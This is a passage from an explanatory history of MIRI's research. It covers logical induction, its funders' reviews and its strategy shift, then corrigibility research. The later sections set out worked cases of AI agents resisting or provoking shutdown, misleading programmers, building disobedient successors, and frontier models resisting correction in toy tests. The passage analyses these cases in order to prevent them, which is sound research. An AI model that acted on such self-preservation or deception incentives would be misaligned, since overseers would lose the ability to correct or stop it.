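Garrabrant and colleagues dropped the demand for certainty from examples and built their method on betting. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on day n is the price at which it must buy or sell that share. A slow deductive process publishes theorems as the days pass. By day n, for example, it might have published everything PA can prove in at most n characters.

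A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders. Its running time on day n may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, so it can't compute every answer. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's cash and shares in every "world" that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A world assigns true or false to each sentence in a way that fits the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", but it may still contain a contradiction that those rules don't reveal. These worlds are the agenda's "impossible possibilities". A trader exploits the market if its value, over all days and all remaining worlds, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

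Under this definition, a trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of the two holdings is worth $10 in every remaining world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead.

The same reasoning applies to digits of π that are too remote to compute in time. Suppose that 7 turns up 10% of the time among them, and that no efficient method can pick out places where it is more or less common. Suppose also that the market always prices "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process settles that digit, and then buys another. Its average profit per share is

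0.10 × $1 − $0.05 = $0.05.

After 1,000 settled shares, the trader has spent $50 and collected about $100. It never has more than 5 cents in an unsettled claim. It can lose money early on if too few of the digits are 7s, but it breaks even when 5% are, and the true share tends to 10%, so its losses are limited while its gains keep growing. If the price were 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, and each price later moves to $1 or $0 when somebody computes the digit.

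Garrabrant and colleagues argue for most of their results by describing a trader who would profit if the result were false. For example, every price converges, because if a price swung forever between two levels, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices form a consistent set of probabilities.

More usefully, a logical inductor can price claims accurately before they are proved. For example, a program may always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no proof covers all inputs at once. Running the program proves the claim for any single input, but takes longer as the inputs grow. The inductor still learns to price the claim about input n near $1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

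The market can also price sentences that refer to their own prices. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it; otherwise it is false and they should sell. The definition requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so between buying and selling there is a price at which the trader does neither. For a sequence of such sentences, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be below 80 cents.

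A logical inductor also trusts its future beliefs. Conditional on later assigning a claim a probability above 95%, it currently assigns that claim a probability of at least about 95%. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the trust is in probabilities, but the result holds only in the limit and covers only later stages of the same reasoner.

The paper lists seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted from such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. One of the ten answers the agenda's question about priors, because the limiting prices give a probability above zero to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including PA. It is less clear whether a logical inductor gives sensible answers about contradictory suppositions, which a theory of logical counterfactuals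 would need.

### Why nobody can use the algorithm

The algorithm starts from a list of all polynomial-time traders and activates one more each day. It scales down any order that could push a trader's losses past its budget in a world not yet ruled out. It then pools the orders in a single fund, in which trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b). If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the fund could too, so it is enough to find prices that the fund can't beat.

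Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Let V(φ) be the price of sentence φ, and T(φ) the number of shares of φ that the fund would buy at the current prices, counting sales as negative. The map replaces each price with

max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))).

This raises the price of whatever the fund wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, keeping prices between $0 and $1. At a point where the map leaves prices unchanged, the fund buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm looks for fractions close enough to this point that the fund gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, which limits its total gains to $1.

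The search for these fractions is too slow to be practical. It tries one list of prices after another and tests each against every combination of truth values for the sentences the fund trades. Thirty sentences have more than a billion combinations. The guarantees are also weak for any finite time, because the prices may take extremely long to become good. There is also no way to focus the method on the question that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

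Recent work suggests that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines whether a program can compute a fixed set of probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic. An older framework gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. The paper instead builds a framework on what is provable, whose probabilities can be defined in arithmetic but still can't be computed by a program. Logical inductors are consistent with this result because a program computes only each day's prices, which may contradict one another, and never the limit they approach.

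Levine points to a use in programs such as FairBot, which could assign a probability to "my opponent cooperates" and revise it while still searching for a proof.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, judged this research before *Logical Induction* was written up. For its 2016 review, it asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on a proof checker that reasons about itself.

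Open Philanthropy's technical advisors were Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed the papers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safe AI. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

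Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the exception of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

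Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because few people were qualified to judge the work, and if the reviewers were wrong, other funders were unlikely to make up for the mistake. Other reasons were that MIRI had explained the alignment problem early and in detail, and that some MIRI staff were moving to machine learning.

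MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because impressing them would take much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence about the research, but it also meant that no review of this kind could count for much against MIRI. In its reply, MIRI (2016) accepted that the criticisms were generally reasonable and called its own predictions low-confidence. Its best counterargument was that two of the papers the reviewers had thought unimportant led directly to logical induction.

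The review was incomplete because the outside academics never saw logical induction, the fifth and strongest result. It was unpublished and MIRI had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, from a presentation. MIRI released the paper on 12 September 2016.

A year later, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was close to what Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. The main reason for the grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research. One expert's enthusiasm is good evidence of a theorem's quality, but much weaker evidence that the theorem will make AI safer.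 Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then funded several other groups. Most of its advisors' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now thought the case for a "nontrivial chance" of extremely valuable results was much more robust.

Dewey focused on that second question in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about an advanced AI system if they couldn't describe it in a way that made them confident it was aligned. But he put the chance that highly reliable agent design, once mature, would help significantly at about 10%. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Few AI researchers had taken up the work, although some were interested in other MIRI topics, such as corrigibility.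 He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and he expected this approach to leave little for the theory to add. He still wanted the research to continue at about its existing size, because hardly anyone else would fund it.

Soares replied that work on logical uncertainty was meant to help with many failures rather than prevent a particular one, because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with it. He hoped a good theory would be useful in the way that Bayesian justifications already were in machine learning. This is a reasonable hope for basic science, but a funder could check very little along the way.

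### MIRI changes course

In July 2016, before the first grant, MIRI announced a machine-learning agenda in *New paper* (2016) and planned to split its time about equally between that and Agent Foundations. From 2017 to 2020 it worked mainly on a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions, according to its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). In December 2020, Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy work had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The Agent Foundations team continued at the same size, though MIRI did not try to expand it.

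In its January 2024 update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It now wanted governments to reach an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The capabilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had surprised some of its staff, and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than they expected.

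At the end of June 2024, the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship, before deciding to part ways. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research as a whole had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

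This resembles the advisors' warning of 2016, but MIRI mentioned only time, while the advisors were considering a case in which transformative AI came within 20 years and deep learning produced it. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the median was nine years away, or about 2032. MIRI's staff had therefore come to expect it well within the advisors' 20 years, the timing under which the advisors thought MIRI's theory least likely to help. MIRI did not conclude that the advisors had been right to prefer research closely tied to machine learning. In the January update, it described most alignment research as avoiding the core difficulties or assuming them away. Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to think that people should not attempt technical alignment with their present mental abilities, and should first find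 ways to enhance human intelligence.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. In a note to the January update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. One reader objected to the pessimism, estimating that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so slow progress was weak evidence that the problem was out of reach. The reader added that conceptual breakthroughs, such as Einstein's in 1905, often look sudden from outside. The point about how little had been tried is fair, but MIRI's decision depended on how much time was left, and it is hard to plan around a breakthrough that might come at any time.

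The research has continued without a central institution. Demski supervises some of it through MATS, and much of the other recent theory comes from people who were never on MIRI's team, including Hutter, Mercier and their respective collaborators.

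## 2015–2026: Making AI accept correction and learn human values

The agenda's two smaller groups of problems, error tolerance and value specification, are based on the assumption that the first goal anyone gives a machine will be partly wrong. People outside MIRI have done most of the later work on these problems.

### Why an agent resists correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. As the agenda argued, such an agent has a reason to resist any change to its goal, because the change would lead to outcomes that score lower on U. This is still true if the agent learns that its programmers meant to give it another goal, U*, because it still judges the change by U. The agent might even pretend to pursue U* until it was powerful enough to avoid correction.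 Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent, one that cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down.

Penalizing deception would still leave the agent with something to gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to mislead them that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues think that building a machine that runs this search is already a mistake, even if the search fails. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooler to counteract the heater.

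Another remedy is to leave the agent unsure what is valuable and let it learn, but such an agent could still resist correction. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and plan to express dissatisfaction if it does anything alarming. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off while it was drugging people. It can learn more about what satisfies people, but this would not correct the programmers' mistake in choosing satisfaction as the goal.

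### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues studied a crude form of correction, a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has two utility functions: U_N, which is for normal work and may be flawed, and U_S, which rewards shutting down. The goal is to combine them so that the agent shuts down if the programmers press the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise maximises U_N.

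Simply switching from U_N to U_S when somebody presses the button doesn't work. Suppose normal work is worth 100, shutting down is worth 10, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing. At a cost of 1, the agent can interfere with the button and cut that chance to 10%. Its options are worth

leave the button alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55
interfere: 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 10 = 90.1.

So the AI interferes. If shutting down were worth 1,000, it would instead try to make the programmers press the button, perhaps by deliberately causing harm.

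Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making the agent indifferent, using the example of a person who keeps a finger on a detonator in case an AI turns against humanity. The 2015 version adds a correction f, which depends on the agent's first action a:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does
f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

E is the expected value. The correction f adds the value the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. In the example, f is 100 − 10 = 90 if the agent leaves the button alone and 99 − 10 = 89 if it interferes. Leaving the button alone is then worth 100 whether or not anybody presses it, and interfering is worth 99. After somebody presses the button, the agent cannot change f, so it maximises U_S and shuts down.

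The same correction makes the agent indifferent to whether its successors obey shutdown commands. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines halt on a shutdown command would lower its utility by 1. If they don't halt, U_S after a press is −1,000, but f rises to 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, which brings the total back to 100. The safe software is worth only 99, so the agent writes the unsafe software. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would not give up any utility, however little, to keep its successors obedient.

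The agent can also gain by pressing its own button after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing damage after every bad outcome so that the programmers would press it.

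Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix this second fault, but that would require a theory of counterfactuals, which decision theory also lacks. They expected the problem with successors to be harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also didn't know how to define a safe shutdown for an agent halfway through a construction project, since stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby.

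Soares and Fallenstein also considered how to give a flawed agent an incentive to have little impact on the world, a problem they call domesticity. The problem is hard even to state, because the agent's memory is part of the physical world and anything the agent tells its programmers changes what they do.

### Deferring to a human who knows better

Utility indifference at best makes an agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for an agent with a positive reason to keep the button. Their robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

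Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. A rational human allows the action only if it is good for her, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

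The advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain, and it can also disappear if the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−6) = 1.8, so the robot acts without asking. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But it also means that people keep control only while the robot estimates that their judgement is reliable enough.

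Later versions of the game relax its assumptions. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot and the human each see only part of the situation, so the robot may have a reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. Giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait for her decision. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a human of limited rationality leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

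Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the robot's model of human values. In one example, an action gives the human either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on her preferences, and a safe alternative gives 1. A sign error, which has a 10% chance of occurring, makes the robot read the −50 as +54. A robot with this error takes the action whatever she says and ignores an order to shut down, because no order can convince it that the action is bad. The error and the harmful case coincide 5% of the time, which produces an average loss of 2.5, more than the game's best possible payoff.

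If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can come out ahead again, with an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid the situation where the button works will do so. Carey's argument is persuasive because a shutdown button is meant for cases where the designers got something else wrong. The button should depend on one small module they can verify, but the off-switch game makes it depend on the robot's whole model of what people value.

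### Indifference to when shutdown comes

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley returned to agents whose goals may have nothing to do with human preferences and proved three theorems about them. Agents that care whether the shutdown button is pressed will try to prevent or cause the press, depending on which they prefer. Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

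All three theorems assume certain conditions, so a designer can look for a condition that an agent could safely violate. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, chose completeness, which roughly means that if an agent has no preference between two options, any improvement to one of them will create a preference. People don't always satisfy this condition. Someone may pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still pick at random once the mint has chocolate chips, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

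Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between "lives" of the same length, but not between lives of different lengths. In his example, an agent cares only about paperclips and can give up one paperclip to make early shutdown less likely.

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
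| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both columns, so the agent allows it, even though it has a goal nobody would want it to have.

Thornley admits some exceptions. The agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the button, or it might build other agents that resist shutdown. He replies that exact copies would share its neutrality, and that making a different kind of successor would give the agent an alignment problem of its own. These points make disobedient successors less likely but don't rule them out.

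Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents in this way. Each agent collected coins in a small grid with a button that delayed its shutdown. It earned less for repeatedly choosing the same lifespan and could not remember its earlier choices, so its best policy was to choose a lifespan at random and then collect as many coins as it could in that time. On new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 both for randomness and for collecting coins in the time chosen. A language model that picked from five written options scored 0.96 and 1.0 respectively.

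The coin score does not count the coins an agent misses by shutting down earlier. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a fully neutral agent would press the delay button only half the time, even if pressing it gave access to vastly more coins. This would not lower its score, because the score compares its result only with the best possible result for the same length of life. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximised the total would prefer the longer life.

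Thorstad doubts that the tradeoff is worthwhile, because Thornley's theorems leave out what happens when people ask an agent to stop. An agent may prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to shut down, and then treat the request as a sign that continuing would be disastrous, much as a dog may drop food it wants to eat when told to. This omission weakens the theorems as an argument for catastrophe. But Thorstad's agent has to care about human preferences and understand them fairly well, and Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training has failed to produce such an agent. An agent may also hear the request and learn nothing from it, as Carey's robot does.

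### Rewards for accepting an update

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) first gives the agent a way to refuse any correction without giving anything up, so that it has no reason to put effort into disabling the button or deceiving its programmers. It then changes the reward for each action to what the agent predicts it would have earned under its original goal if it had refused correction, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent maximises only this immediate reward.

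Suppose an agent gets 10 for going straight to a target and refusing shutdown, 9 for disabling the shutdown signal on the way, and 5 for going straight there but accepting shutdown. After the change, going straight there and accepting shutdown is worth 10 plus the bonus, which is the most the agent can get.

Hudson's method resembles utility indifference, but its prediction assumes that the agent refuses a shutdown, whereas the 2015 formula assumes that nobody presses the button. The agent gains nothing by building an arm that presses the button if a coin lands tails, because refusing to shut down would still leave it with tails. An extension of the method covers successors. The method's main weakness is that the agent has no incentive to avoid blocking updates when doing so has no downside for it, so the designers must make sure that every way of blocking them has one.

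In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proved that no single reward added up over time can satisfy all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down, tamper with its reward, and reach catastrophes that the reward wrongly scores as good. Hudson's agents fall outside this result because they maximise only immediate reward. In place of a single reward, Nayebi ranks five utilities: deferring to the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. Success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. In a one-step off-switch game, an agent with this ranking always waits for the human.

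Nayebi's ranking also includes a formula for low impact, which the agenda lacked. The formula measures how much an action changes the agent's expected scores on a set of side objectives, such as keeping the power supply intact. A corrigible agent can still do harm if its overseers aren't vigilant. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent that somebody has tampered with will ever stop being corrigible, although checks over a limited period are possible.

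*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach and proposes giving the AI the goal of shutting itself down. The AI is kept in an inner box within an outer one, and if it becomes able to escape the inner box, it presses the shutdown button. The paper gives an informal theorem that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI this way, assuming that the developers anticipate every dangerous capability, capabilities don't jump too far at once, the AI really pursues the goal of shutdown, and people don't push ahead after a shutdown. Making the AI pursue the intended goal is a problem for the other proposals too, because an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have chosen the right reward.

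### Learning values from examples

Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system that pursues a cure for cancer by kidnapping test subjects and covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories. Its makers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but nobody can write out everything that phrase covers. The agenda proposes that machines learn values from labelled examples, just as a program can learn to recognise cats in photographs even though nobody can write a rule for doing so.

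Training examples are consistent with many different lessons. If the training set labels happy humans as good and suffering humans as bad, the simplest lesson may be that human-shaped things showing happy emotions are good. A system that learned this might build many simple animatronic figures that mimic happiness. Ambiguity identification is the problem of getting the system to detect that its examples don't distinguish people from imitations, and to request clarification.

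The system can't ask about everything, so it also needs to know which ambiguities matter a great deal to people, such as whether the figures are really human, and which usually don't, such as whether there is a breeze. This requires operator modelling, which means building a model of the people in charge and extracting their preferences from it. Soares and Fallenstein thought inverse reinforcement learning was a good start. It assumes that a person is maximising some reward and works backwards from their behaviour to find it. But the method has to keep working as the model becomes more accurate and represents the operator as part of the world.

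Even a perfect model of the operators would not settle questions that they can't answer themselves, such as what they would want if they were better people. The agenda calls this normative uncertainty and treats it as a mainly philosophical problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested having the system work out what the operators would conclude with more information and more time to think.

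In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues took up some of these problems in trained systems in MIRI's machine-learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The paper illustrates ambiguity with a well-known parable about a neural network trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network learned only to measure brightness. Active learning keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and requests labels that would distinguish between them, such as a label for an American tank in sunshine. But its guarantees usually require new cases to resemble the old ones, and they fail if, for example, the Soviets start to disguise their tanks.

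Developers now train language models on human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The second model is a crude operator model. In a related method, a model judges the answers against a list of written principles, which let developers state some of what the examples leave open. Neither method ensures that the system will notice an important ambiguity and ask about it. Hudson mentions models that became sycophantic because their training rewarded user approval, a mild version of the animatronics problem. Nayebi objects that both methods combine all norms into one score, so nothing guarantees that obeying the off switch will outweigh doing the task.

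Hudson considers this kind of training largely successful so far, but it relies on developers being able to correct the remaining faults after release. Cullen and colleagues note that frontier models have resisted shutdown or correction in various toy settings. But Thorstad thinks this evidence is too limited to show that future models would resist when a catastrophe was at stake.

### Does understanding human values solve the problem?

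In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. He thought MIRI had expected this to be a hard part of alignment and that its researchers should therefore be more optimistic. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable system to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them.

In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a system smart enough to figure out its intended goals would not necessarily pursue them. They point out that humans know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this knowledge doesn't make them find contraceptives abhorrent. A model's good answers about ethics are therefore weak evidence about what it will pursue.

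Barnett still has a point about value specification. The agenda treated getting a machine to learn the right distinctions from examples as an open technical problem, and a language model can easily explain why an animatronic figure is not a happy person. Developers can use such judgements to train other systems, which makes part of the problem easier. It remains an open question whether the judgements would stay reliable if a smarter system searched for outcomes that they overrate.

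The agenda claims that people can't safely delegate alignment work to machines. One risk is that a system might understand exactly what its programmers want from its research and still have a reason to mislead them. Soares and Fallenstein also warned that people may not yet know exactly what they are asking for. They thought people might be able to ask a highly intelligent system for better approximations to ideal Bayesian reasoning, because probability theory defines what the system should approximate. Without that theory, it would be far harder to delegate the task of "finding good ways to revise how confident you are".

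They did allow for having early smarter-than-human machines design safer systems, if people could trust the research enough. The formal work on corrigibility makes such a request more precise, because people could compare a machine's proposed design with the conditions Hudson and Nayebi state. But Nayebi's result on tampered agents means that no general procedure could check every agent this way.
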